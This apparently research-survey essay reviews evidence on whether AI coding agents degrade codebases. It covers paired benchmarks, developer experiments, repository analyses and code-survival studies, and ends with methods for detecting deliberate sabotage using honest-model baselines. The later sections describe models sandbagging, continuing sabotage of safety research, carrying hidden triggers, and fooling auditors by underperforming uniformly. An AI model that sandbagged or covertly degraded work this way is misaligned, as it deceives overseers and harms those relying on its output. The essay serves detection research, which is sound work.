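Of the 1,996 pairs, 346 succeeded only on the developers' version and 66 only on the agent's, which gives the 14-point gap. Part of that gap is automatic, because an attempt counts as a failure if the agent starts from code that already fails a test and doesn't repair it, however well it does the new task. This doesn't affect the 5.6-point gap on the new task. Averaged over the ten combinations of system and model, that gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

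In one episode, an agent worked on a library that reads diffs, files that list the lines a change adds and removes. Its first task was to add a function that reads a diff from a string. The developers had wrapped the string so that the library could read it like a file. The agent instead split the string into lines, which dropped the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let the library's main class accept strings too. When the agent started from the developers' version, it wrapped the string and passed. When it started from its own version, it found and reused the code that split the string, and failed for the same reason.

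This problem is cumulative but often easy to spot. In 28% of the cases where the agent started from failing code, it had produced no valid change for the preceding task, which any owner would notice. In another 26%, the failures involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, and some of these probably occurred only because the agent had chosen a different interface from the developers. In 38%, the code ran but behaved wrongly, which rerunning the tests would reveal.

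The row for code that passes all earlier tests is the closest match to slow degradation, because all the earlier work looked acceptable. Pan and colleagues also removed 28 pairs from this group where the agent's code already did the later task or the tests could not run. In the remaining 619, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). For the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points (−3.8 to +1.6). By either measure, agents did not do detectably worse when building on their own code.

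### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, then, researchers took agent-written code that had passed the available tests of earlier behaviour and asked an agent to build on it. Patel and colleagues found an average drop of about 5.5 points, while the interval from Pan and colleagues excludes a drop of more than half a point on the comparable measure. (The 5.6-point gap across all of SWE-Maintain is almost the same as the gap in CodeThread, but this is a coincidence. More than 90% of it comes from code that already failed tests.)

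One explanation is that SWE-Maintain's clean cases are unusually easy. A case counts as clean only if the agent did the earlier tasks correctly. When agents started from the developers' code, they solved 54.3% of later tasks in the clean group and 23.7% in the other group. The developers wrote the starting code in both groups, so the clean group must contain easier projects and tasks, more capable agents, or both.

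This limits what the result tells us, though the comparison is still fair because each pair uses the same agent and the same task. The median project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines. There may be only one or two sensible ways to write a change that small, in which case the agent's version will look much like the developers' and can add little technical debt. Three changes are also very few compared with months of work. I expect bad structure to matter more in a large project, where a developer can't read everything, and CodeThread's largest drop was on a benchmark with bigger tasks. But nobody has run the same test on projects of different sizes while holding the rest constant.

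The later tasks also differ in how much they depend on the earlier work. In CodeThread, the later task concerns the functions that the agent has just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are functionally independent of the earlier ones, so bad earlier code would often not affect the later task. However, the SWE-Maintain data don't clearly support this explanation. When an agent's earlier change touched more of the functions that the next task needed, the agent was more likely to succeed only on its own version, with odds about 2.2 times as high for each standard deviation increase in overlap. The estimated increase in failing only on its own version was smaller and could easily be zero.

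CodeThread is biased in the opposite direction. Besides the filter and the descriptions, another source of bias is the bug report or feature request that begins the later task, because someone wrote it about the developers' code. It may mention an error message that the agent's version never produces, which would make the report harder to act on. For SWE-Maintain, the researchers checked that later instructions didn't depend on details of the developers' earlier patches.

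The studies' findings are also more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Both groups say that agents' code passed the earlier tests, but a test suite checks only some of what code does. If a project had a test for the missing time zone in the example above, the agent's code would fail it, and SWE-Maintain would count that as an inherited test failure. Without that test, the same code in CodeThread would look functionally correct but harder to maintain. Much of the added difficulty in both studies may therefore come from agents changing behaviour that later work relies on. Neither study found much evidence that complicated or verbose code itself makes the next agent fail.

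This would be a more useful finding than either headline result, but it is still a hypothesis because most of the failures in CodeThread have no known cause. A direct test would keep only pairs whose functions behave identically, including on bad inputs, and run each later task several times on both versions. If agents still did worse on the agent-written functions, the structure of those functions would be the likely reason.

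### Developers building on AI-assisted code

In both of these studies, agents do the later work. The best evidence about human workers comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, producing 39 solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second, 75 other participants each extended one randomly assigned solution without AI help.

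The median time for the second task was 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on code written without AI. The 37-minute difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on the AI-assisted code. The quality of the resulting code did not differ significantly either.

This is good evidence against a very large harm from AI assistance on a task of this kind, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had wanted 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The times are also rough, because about half of all participants didn't finish in one sitting, so the researchers used people's own estimates for 67 of them.

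Dropouts could hide some of the harm. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and if bad code makes people give up, those it affected most have no completion time. The first phase also wasn't randomised. The researchers gave AI assistants to people who already liked using them, and that group included more Java beginners. Without AI, the group might have written worse code because of its inexperience, and the AI's help might have offset this.

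The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly with tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. No participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. In the typical first-phase solution, a person steered the AI through a feature of one or two hundred lines, which is very different from an agent working alone for months. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on code from autonomous agents, but judged that recruiting enough developers was infeasible. We therefore know little about how well people can maintain such code, which matters a lot to any company that expects its staff to take over if the agents turn out to be untrustworthy.

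### When both versions succeed but one costs more

A success rate counts two working solutions as equal even if one took far more effort. For AI agents, the easiest measure of effort is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for. In the 325 pairs in SWE-Maintain where the agents succeeded on both versions, they used about 3% more tokens on their own code, which is within the noise. One of the five systems, OpenHands, used 19% more.

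Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, looked for a link between code quality and effort in 465 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by coding agents. Four AI reviewers examined each one, and a fifth agent fixed the problems they reported. The researchers repeated this with three models. At a given number of changed lines, each extra point of CodeHealth went with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. A typical healthy pull request, with a score of 9.7, used 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one, with a score of 2.8.

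Borg, who also led *Echoes of AI*, works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth and gave the team access to the scoring tool. But the team registered its main hypothesis and analysis before reading any of the review results, which limits how much it could have influenced them.

A bigger concern is that the study compares different changes in different projects instead of using matched pairs, so unhealthy code might take more work to review for many reasons. File size seems to be the main one. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy group, and the reviewers' tool for reading files returned at most 500 lines at a time. Once the researchers adjusted for file size, the link between CodeHealth and review effort was no longer distinguishable from zero for any of the three models.

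Gullstrand Heander and colleagues suggest that bad structure raises costs through file size, since poorly divided code tends to end up in long files. That is plausible, but the agents in this study added little of the length. The median pull request accounted for at most 4.2% of the content of the files it changed. The result is therefore better evidence that long files are expensive to work in than that these agents made the code worse.

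It also shows why effort is a useful second outcome. The reviewers wrote about as many comments on unhealthy code as on healthy code, so counting only the comments would have missed the extra effort. Nobody graded the comments, so their quality may have differed. An agent that slowly lengthened every file in a project could make later work harder for a long time before anything failed.

### Four companies and one specification

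All of these experiments start from a project that someone else designed. An agent that works alone for months also chooses the modules, the data formats and the libraries, and a paired test of one small change can't measure the effect of those choices. Measuring that would require two teams to each build the whole system.

Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus came closest to this in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (2009). They invited 81 companies to bid for one software project. Thirty-five responded, and four of those independently built the system from the same specification. These are the four Java applications that Sjøberg and colleagues later used to study code smells. Each is a real counterfactual for the other three, because it is what the customer would have had if a different company had done the work.

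Although the four companies had good reason to do the job well, their systems differed considerably in how easy they were to maintain, and the researchers rated the reproducibility of maintainability as low.

So a single baseline author is not enough. Suppose an agent had built a fifth system, and an evaluator compared it with one company's version. If changes to the agent's system took longer, $D$ would be positive, but it might have been negative with another company as the baseline. Even if the agent's system were the hardest of the five to change, that would be weak evidence of anything unusual, because the system of any equally competent team would come last one time in five by chance.

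The later maintenance study also shows how hard it is to use human workers to compare whole systems. Its six developers had already solved the same tasks once when they started on their second system. With so few people, the effects of practice and ability are hard to separate from those of the code. AI workers in fresh sessions would avoid the practice effect, and an evaluator could run them hundreds of times on each system.

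Even four complete systems are only a partial counterfactual for months of agent work, because the companies all built to one fixed specification, while users' requests develop over the course of a live project. An evaluator who wanted to reproduce that would have to keep several teams working for as long as the agent does, each with its own users.

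## Estimating the comparison from real repositories

Paired experiments and the four-company project both depended on someone doing the same work more than once. A live project has only one history, but its owner can still estimate how it would have turned out without the agent, using evidence such as similar projects that never used the agent, the project's own past, or code that people added over the same period.

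The crudest estimate compares a project before and after it starts using an agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) gives these figures for ten projects that adopted the agent OpenHands. All ten sped up, and their combined commits rose from 270 to 1,841. But some had made six commits or fewer beforehand, and a new project will usually speed up whatever tools it uses.

### Comparing the change with similar projects

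Difference-in-differences subtracts the change that similar projects went through without the agent. Suppose a project's total cognitive complexity is 1,000 when the agent arrives and 1,300 a year later, while similar projects without an agent go from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect is

$$(1300 - 1000) - (1200 - 1000) = 100.$$

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the agent the project would have changed by as much as the others did. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the project and the others followed similar trends before the agent arrived. Suppose the project was already growing by 20 points a month and the others had been growing more slowly. At that pace the project would have reached 1,240 without the agent, so about 40 of the 100 points would come from the bad match. Comparing earlier trends would reveal this problem, but not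 the effect of a new investor who arrived in the same month as the agent and asked for twice as many features.

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this method to 806 open-source repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file. To find controls, they estimated how likely each repository was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and its past activity, with the last six months entered separately. They matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had similar probabilities and the same main programming language, which gave 1,380 controls. They used the months without Cursor to predict how each adopter would have developed without it, and subtracted that prediction from what happened.

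Speed rose only briefly. In the first month, adopters made 55% more commits than predicted and added several times as many lines. The gain in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, with no significant gain after that. Complexity and warnings from a rule checker stayed high. The table shows the average effects over all months after adoption, with estimates from a second statistical method for comparison.

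| Outcome | Main method | Alternative method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | +2.6% | −0.7% |
| Lines added | +28.6%* | +53.6%* |
| Rule-checker warnings | +30.3%* | −10.5% |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6%* | −3.8% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −0.3% |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.)

The 42% rise is in the codebase's total complexity, which goes up as a project grows. He and colleagues therefore also modelled how size, speed and complexity affect one another from month to month. In that model, codebase growth explained most of the extra complexity, while adopting Cursor added about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings.

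We want the effect for a fixed set of features, which neither figure quite measures. The four companies all built the same system, but the adopters may have built more features than their controls. The 42% figure includes any extra features as harm, while the 9% figure excludes any harm from code that was longer than it needed to be. The effect we want could well lie between the two.

In the same model, doubling a project's complexity was associated with about 39% fewer lines added the next month. (He and colleagues write 64.5%, but their coefficient is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, and $2^{-0.718} \approx 0.61$.) A 42% rise in complexity would mean about 22% fewer lines, and a 9% rise about 6% fewer. These drops are too small to explain why the early gains disappeared, because complexity would have to reach roughly four times its original level to cancel those gains. He and colleagues suspect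 that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

The alternative method's results, in the last column of the table, are a bigger problem for the quality findings. This method estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters and adjusts only for what projects looked like before adoption, while the main method also uses data from later months. He and colleagues suggest that the groups were too small for the alternative method to detect a real effect. Small groups may partly explain the disagreement, but the 95% interval around the alternative method's complexity estimate runs from about −23% to +20%, which excludes the main method's estimate of 42%. He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results. Until someone explains the disagreement, the rise in complexity is plausible but not established.

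*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) uses the main method again for agents that submit whole pull requests. Complexity rose by 35% in 401 projects with no visible earlier AI use and by 43% in 117 projects that already used AI editors. Commits rose by 36% in the first group and by an insignificant 3% in the second. But in the second group, complexity was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request. The agent pull requests can't have caused that gap, so either these projects were on a different path from their controls or someone had used an agent earlier without leaving a record.

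### Extending the project's own past

If there are no suitable controls, an evaluator can use the project's earlier trend as the baseline. This is an interrupted time series. Let $t$ be the month, $t_0$ the month of adoption, and $A_t$ a variable that is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards. A simple version is

$$Y_t = a + bt + cA_t + dA_t(t - t_0),$$

where $b$ is the earlier trend, $c$ is the jump at adoption and $d$ is the change in trend. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) uses a model of this kind for many repositories at once, with a separate starting level for each and an adjustment for age. For slow degradation, $d$ matters most, because an agent that does a little damage each month may cause no jump at all.

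In the example above, the project would have reached 1,240 on its earlier trend of 20 points a month, so the estimated effect is 60 instead of 100. This is the better estimate if the project would have kept its pace without the agent. But if the similar projects had also been growing by 20 points a month and then slowed down, perhaps because the whole field was maturing, the project would probably have slowed down too, and 100 would be closer to the truth. An upgrade to the measuring tool can also look like an effect of the agent, unless a control group shows the same jump.

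Niemeyer and Wessel (2026), in *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, used this method on 1,091 open-source Python repositories to look for effects of the spread of generative AI. Code debt began to grow faster in small and medium projects. In large projects, code debt stayed stable, architectural debt fell faster than before, and design debt rose. The direction of the change therefore depended on the size of the project and the kind of debt. Three sizes and three kinds of debt give at least nine trends to examine, and some may change by chance or because of something other than AI that affected Python projects around the same time.

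### Following what happens to each change

A project-wide score mixes the agent's work with everyone else's. Other researchers have instead followed individual changes after developers accepted them. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 302,600 commits whose records name an AI assistant, from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran rule checkers on the code just before and after each commit to tie each new warning to the change that caused it. They found 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were likely errors and 4.7% were security issues. Of the 464,900 they could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the repository.

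There is nothing to compare these figures with, although they sound bad. Estimating $D$ requires knowing how many issues human developers would have introduced in the same work, and how many of those would remain. Liu and colleagues chose not to include a human comparison because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, and an unreliable baseline, they thought, could be worse than none.

Some other results are less alarming. The AI commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, although the counting rules favour the assistants. An issue counts as introduced only if it is on a line the commit changed, while any issue that disappears counts as fixed. But the commits introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. Of the issues less than three months old, 21.3% were still present, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old, so developers seem to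 remove most of these issues early or not at all. Some removals are accidental, since an issue counts as resolved if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five agents and from people. Within 90 days of merging, developers had reverted 11.5% of the human pull requests, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent that developers give whole tasks to. The revert rates for the other three agents did not differ detectably from the human rate.

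This is only weak evidence that Codex writes better code than people do, because users choose which tasks to give it. The two groups also come from partly different repositories. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories, in which all five agents together opened 9,750 pull requests. The Codex revert rate is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them come from other repositories. Kraishan detected reverts from the messages of later commits to the pull request's most-changed file, so some of those commits may have undone someone else's work.

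Other studies of this kind contradict each other. According to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of needing a verified fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones, while Xia and Miller found that agent code lasted about as long as human code. The studies differed in which projects they covered, what they measured and how they measured it. To find out how much of the disagreement came from measurement, Rahman and colleagues analysed a single dataset in many ways.

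### How long a line of code survives

Rahman and colleagues compared human code with code from Devin and from four agents that people supervise more closely (GitHub Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). The dataset contains 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 open-source repositories.

The study used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to measure how long patients live. The lifetime of a line of code runs from when developers merge it until someone changes or deletes it. Most lines were still unchanged when the study ended, and a line from July had had less time to change than one from January, so a simple average lifetime would be misleading. Survival analysis avoids this by comparing, at each age, only the lines that are still unchanged and under observation.

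The result is a hazard ratio. Suppose that on a given day after merging, 10 in every 10,000 human-written lines that have not yet been changed are edited. A hazard ratio of 1.5 means 15 in every 10,000 such agent-written lines are edited that day, and a ratio of 0.8 means 8 are. A ratio above 1 means agent code changes sooner.

Reading this as a sign of quality assumes that equally good agent and human code would be under the same pressure to change. That assumption fails if developers use the agent mostly in projects where all code is rewritten often. Using a single ratio also assumes that the gap stays the same over time, but here it did not. Agent lines changed slightly sooner than human lines in the first weeks and later after about two months.

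Rahman and colleagues varied nine choices that any such study has to make. The table shows how each one affected the result for Devin. Single numbers are hazard ratios.

| Choice | Options | Result for Devin's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to follow a line | Through moves and renames, or by line number (both on a sample) | 1.29 or 0.99 |
| Which files to keep | Without bundled and generated files, or with them | 0.90 or 0.39 |
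| What counts once | A line, a pull request, or a block of adjacent lines | 0.90, 1.19 or 1.56 |
| What counts as a change | Any edit, or only edits to the code's structure | 0.90 or 0.85 |
| Where to compare | Across all repositories, or only within the same one | 0.90 or 1.06 |
| How long to follow the code | At least five months, or at least eight | 0.90 or 1.70 |
| How to compute uncertainty | Lines as independent, or grouped by repository | 95% interval of 0.88–0.91 or 0.43–1.89 |
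| How to judge why code changed | Keyword rules, or language models | Reasons differ from those for human code, or do not |
| How to identify who changed it | The commit's author, or also its named co-authors | Agents made 14.3% or 16.2% of the changes |

One pull request causes several of these swings. It added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the data, and people later changed only 4.8% of them. When every line counts equally, this pull request makes Devin's code look durable, and removing it raises the hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. The eight-month requirement has a similar effect because it happens to exclude the same pull request.

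Suppose a developer deletes a 1,000-line file that an agent wrote. An analysis that treats lines as independent counts this as 1,000 pieces of evidence that the agent's code doesn't last, although the developer made only one decision. Clustering the errors by repository corrects for this. It allows the outcomes of lines in the same repository to be correlated, so the amount of evidence depends mostly on the number of repositories. For Devin, treating the lines as independent made the interval about 50 times too narrow.

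### Running every reasonable analysis

If a researcher publishes the result of only one combination of choices, readers can't tell whether another combination would have reversed it. To address this, a researcher can run every reasonable combination, or specification, and plot the estimates from lowest to highest in a specification curve. Rahman and colleagues built one from 88 specifications, with 22 for each group of agents across all repositories and another 22 for each group within the same repositories. The table shows the number of specifications in which agent code changed later than human code, did not differ significantly, or changed sooner.

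| Comparison | Lines as independent (later / no difference / sooner) | Clustered by repository (later / no difference / sooner) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devin, across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |

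When lines are treated as independent, 15 of the 22 specifications in the first row show Devin's code changing sooner than human code. Clustering reduces that to 3, no more than the researchers found after randomly shuffling the authorship labels. Devin's code appeared weaker mostly because the first analysis counted related lines as separate evidence.

This doesn't mean that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 repositories contained both, and a comparison within them could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed more than about three times as fast as human code, or less than a third as fast. It would probably have missed the difference if an agent's code needed changing twice as often.

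The result for the supervised agents is more robust. Their code tended to last longer than human code, and this held in more specifications than chance would explain. Most of the effect comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories.

All 22 specifications in each row use the same data, so 13 agreeing results are much weaker evidence than 13 separate studies. Some of the methods are also much less accurate than others. In a manual check of the changes each method recorded, following lines by number was right only 36% of the time, compared with 99% for following them through moves and renames. A specification curve can show whether a conclusion is fragile, but using a bad method in many specifications doesn't make it more reliable.

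Rahman and colleagues also ran approximations of five published designs on their data, and each result changed when they varied a single choice. Xia and Miller had reported that agent code received more bug fixes, with a hazard ratio of 1.49. On the new data, the ratio was 0.68 when bug fixes were identified by keyword rules and 1.37 when they were identified with help from language models, and neither differed significantly from 1. Kraishan had found less follow-up work per changed line for some agents than for people. Once the analysis accounted for differences between repositories, no agent differed from people on this measure.

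### Good code and neglected code

Even a perfectly measured lifetime is hard to interpret. People leave code alone when it works, but also when nobody uses it or everyone is afraid to change it. The 36,537 lines in Devin's largest pull request may be excellent, or they may sit in files nobody has had a reason to open. An agent that wanted to damage a project could write code so tangled that developers worked around it instead of changing it, and that code would last a long time.

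The same neglect would make the agent look worse in Liu and colleagues' data, where a surviving warning counts as debt. If developers abandon a messy file, its lines raise the agent's survival figures and its warnings raise the agent's debt figures. Neither increase shows whether the mess slowed anyone down.

A short life is ambiguous too, because developers change good code to add features or adjust its formatting. Rahman and colleagues' data include one commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy a formatting check, which the usual method counts as 128 modifications. After correcting for classification errors, they estimated that about one in four commits that modified code fixed a defect, whether Devin, the supervised agents or people had written the code.

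### Uncertain authors and contaminated controls

All of these methods depend on knowing which work came from an agent, and the records are unreliable. Rahman et al. checked 325 pull requests that their source dataset credited to agents. Agents had made the substantive changes in 88.9% of them, sometimes together with people, and 6.2% were human work. A Cursor settings file is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone on the project tried the tool. He et al. found larger effects on quality in projects where the people who edited those files also made at least 80% of the commits, as we would expect if light users were diluting the average.

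Adopters also differ from non-adopters in ways that matching can miss. Repositories with Devin's code had a median of nine contributors, compared with four elsewhere, and a bigger team may change code more often regardless of who wrote it. A company that controls its own projects can do better than matching by choosing at random which modules the agent maintains.

Contaminated controls are harder to avoid because human developers now use AI too. In a sample of 200 supposedly human pull requests, Rahman et al. estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI use that the dataset had missed. Nobody can count the developers who used an assistant on their own computer and left no sign. The Cursor study has the same problem. He et al. describe their estimates as the effect of adding Cursor to current practice, which already included other AI tools, not the effect of AI compared with none.

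Suppose a share $c$ of the control code secretly comes from agents like the one under study and is just as good or bad as its labelled code. The measured difference is then

$$D_{\text{measured}} = (1 - c)\,D.$$

If the true gap is 10 points and 40% of the control code comes from such agents, the study will measure a gap of only 6. It will understate benefits in the same way. In a company where one agent writes nearly all the code, $c$ is close to 1, and a comparison between teams would show almost no difference even if the agent were doing serious damage everywhere.

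*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) presents a study design that would avoid this problem by using old human work, but there are no results yet. The researchers plan to give agents issues that developers resolved before 2021, along with the code as it stood at the time, and compare each agent's fix with the developers' fix. The human fixes should be almost free of AI-generated code, but they will reflect the practices of several years ago, and the agents may have seen some of the original fixes in their training data.

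The researchers then plan to estimate how a whole project would have developed under an agent by adding the difference in quality metrics for each issue to the project's historical record, release by release. This assumes that the effects of separate changes simply add up, so Coppola and colleagues call the result a first-order approximation. Each agent fix starts from code that human developers wrote, so the agent never builds on its own earlier shortcuts. If those shortcuts make later ones more likely or more damaging, the estimate will miss that part of the decline.

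## Using an honest model as the baseline

Human work is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to use an agent, but a poor one for detecting sabotage. A human baseline would have flagged all 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested, because each model's code had higher erosion than the average human repository.

To look for sabotage, the evaluator has to ask whether this agent does worse than an honest agent of equal ability would. That calls for an honest-model baseline, the results of an AI model that the evaluator assumes is trying to do the work well. The gap to human work then splits into two parts:

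$$Q_{\text{human}} - Q_{\text{agent}} = (Q_{\text{human}} - Q_{\text{honest}}) + (Q_{\text{honest}} - Q_{\text{agent}}).$$

An agent with an erosion score of 0.74, for example, is 0.40 worse than the human average of 0.34. But the average agent scores 0.68, so 0.34 of that gap is normal for agents and only the remaining 0.06 could be sabotage.

Ideally, $Q_{\text{honest}}$ would come from the suspected model with its bad intentions removed. Nobody can run that model, so evaluators have to use a substitute.

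### The candidates

The developer's previous model is the obvious baseline, because people have already used it for months. The usual reason for trusting such a model is that it would have shown warning signs during that use if it had a consistent harmful goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, gives this reason for trusting the company's earlier models, which it considers too bad at keeping secrets to have hidden such a goal. A previous model also tends to share the new one's coding habits.

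The honest model is usually less capable than the model being checked. A new model that could do much better than its predecessor could perform only as well and still look normal. An older model also isn't always better behaved. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models research tasks in which another model had already begun some sabotage. Claude Opus 4.6 actively continued it 3% of the time, while the newer Opus 4.7 never did.

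A model from another developer is less likely to have the same hidden fault, but more likely to differ for innocent reasons, since each developer's models have their own habits.

Comparing a suspected model with itself under different instructions keeps its ability fixed. But if the model improves when urged to do its best, that doesn't show it had been withholding effort, because ordinary models also improve when urged. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models that nobody suspected of anything wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. A panel of AI judges then compared pairs of texts without knowing which prompt had produced which. Texts written with an appeal to perform well won 76.8% of comparisons against texts written without one. A model that wanted to do harm might also keep doing it whatever the prompt asked for.

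The evaluator can instead compare the model's work on safety research with its work on something it has no reason to harm. This doesn't depend on any other model being honest, but it can only find selective harm, and the two kinds of work may not be equally hard.

The last candidate is a model so weak that nobody thinks it could plan covertly. Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025) tried this in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other team had to find those two and could compare every model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest.

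In the first phase, it got four of the five wrong. One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, was a much larger Llama model that the first team had trained to imitate the small one. The investigators put the chance that it was sandbagging at 25% and called it the only model fit to deploy. They put 95% on Yew, which was a copy of the trusted model itself, padded with layers that did nothing. Yew looked like a bigger model, so they expected more of it. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so the investigators probably exaggerated these percentages.)

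### How the choice decides the verdict

SlopCodeBench shows how much an evaluator's conclusion depends on the baseline. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average erosion of 0.76, which the table compares with several defensible baselines.

| Baseline | Its erosion | How much worse Opus 4.7 looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, with the prompt that warns against bad structure | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Human repositories | 0.34 | 0.42 |
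| GPT-5.5, with the plain prompt | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.5 with the plain prompt looks like a fair match for Opus 4.7 because the two did about equally well on the main task, passing the core tests at 66.8% and 65.8% of checkpoints respectively. Against that baseline, Opus 4.7 degraded its code by 0.27, which is a lot. But nothing suggests that the degradation was deliberate, and Opus 4.7's two predecessors scored almost the same, so this is probably just how that family of models writes code.

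The prompt matters as much as the model. GPT-5.5's scores with and without the warning differ by 0.28, slightly more than the gap between its plain run and Opus 4.7. If an evaluator had used the run with the warning as the honest baseline, the plain run would have looked like sabotage, even though both runs came from the same model.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes it files and command output, can matter too. Kimi K2.5 had an erosion of 0.71 or 0.72 in each of three harnesses. GLM 5.1 also had similar erosion in two of them (0.71 and 0.70), but it passed the core tests at 40.3% of checkpoints in one and 20.4% in the other. An evaluator could therefore ignore the harness when measuring only erosion, but not when measuring whether features work.

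A baseline therefore consists of a model, a harness and a prompt. The evaluator should run the honest model with the suspect model's harness, prompt and effort setting, because the effort setting also affected erosion in newer models.

### When the baseline has the same fault

All of this assumes that the baseline model is honest. Let $s$ be how far a model falls short of its own honest work. If the two models are equally able, the measured gap is

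$$D_{\text{measured}} = s_{\text{suspect}} - s_{\text{baseline}}.$$

If the baseline model and the agent being tested both fall short by 10 points, the gap between them is zero. The evaluator could check the baseline against another model, but would then have to trust that model.

In practice, trust in the baseline model comes from its clean record, which is weak evidence about slow degradation. A model that wrote slightly worse code than it could might leave no trace, whereas a data leak probably would. Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle act only in ways that go unnoticed for many months, though it considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models.

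Models with related training can also have related faults. Anthropic notes that training a model on an earlier model's outputs often passes on that model's tendencies, and Mythos Preview's training began with reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models. The nearly equal erosion across three generations of Opus in the table above is therefore weaker evidence that the erosion is harmless. The models could share a harmless habit, or a fault that comparisons within the family would never reveal.

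In one real case, a fault passed from one model to another. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its prompt mentioned certain topics that are politically sensitive in China. A smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, showed the same bias, often more strongly. An evaluator might have picked that smaller model as a baseline because a different company built the original Llama, and would then have found R1 normal or even better than normal.

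Using several baseline models helps if their faults are independent, but five models that learned from the same outputs are little better than one. Having people maintain a few modules also helps. If every model's work fell further behind those modules each quarter, the evaluator would know that agreement among the models was not reassuring, although the comparison couldn't show what an honest agent would have achieved.

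### Matching for ability

It is hard to choose an honest model of equal ability when the suspect model can influence how able it looks. Suppose a model could complete 80% of all tasks. If it holds back only on safety work and completes 60% of those tasks, its other results still show an ability of 80%, so the evaluator compares it with an honest model at that level and finds a shortfall of 20 points. If it holds back on everything and completes 60% of all tasks, the evaluator compares it with an honest model that also completes 60% and finds no shortfall.

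Cedar's creators had it underperform across many tasks because they expected this to look less suspicious, and the investigators found nothing odd in its answers. The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the investigators flagged it for those. That was their only success, and they also wrongly accused all three honest models.

One way around this is to train the suspect model until it stops holding back, then use the result as the baseline. Taylor and colleagues let the investigators train each model on a single correct answer from a stronger model in the second phase of the contest. Cedar improved so much that their estimate rose from 25% to 96%. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a later study in which training on a weak model's demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers), recovered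 88–99% of full performance. Reinforcement learning alone gained almost nothing on Olympiad mathematics, because the model never produced the right answers, so there was nothing to reward.

This is probably the best available check on a model that underperforms everywhere, but it is biased towards finding sandbagging. Training on one answer also raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. Oak's secret trigger raised its hacking score by 13 points, which is how much it had been holding back, but training raised the score by 36. A baseline built from the retrained Oak would have overstated the sandbagging almost threefold.

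Retraining also requires a good answer to train on, which is easy to get for a science question but much harder for the design of a module that people will extend for years. In the contest, researchers had trained the models to sandbag as a reflex, which may be easier to remove than a strategy a model arrived at by itself.

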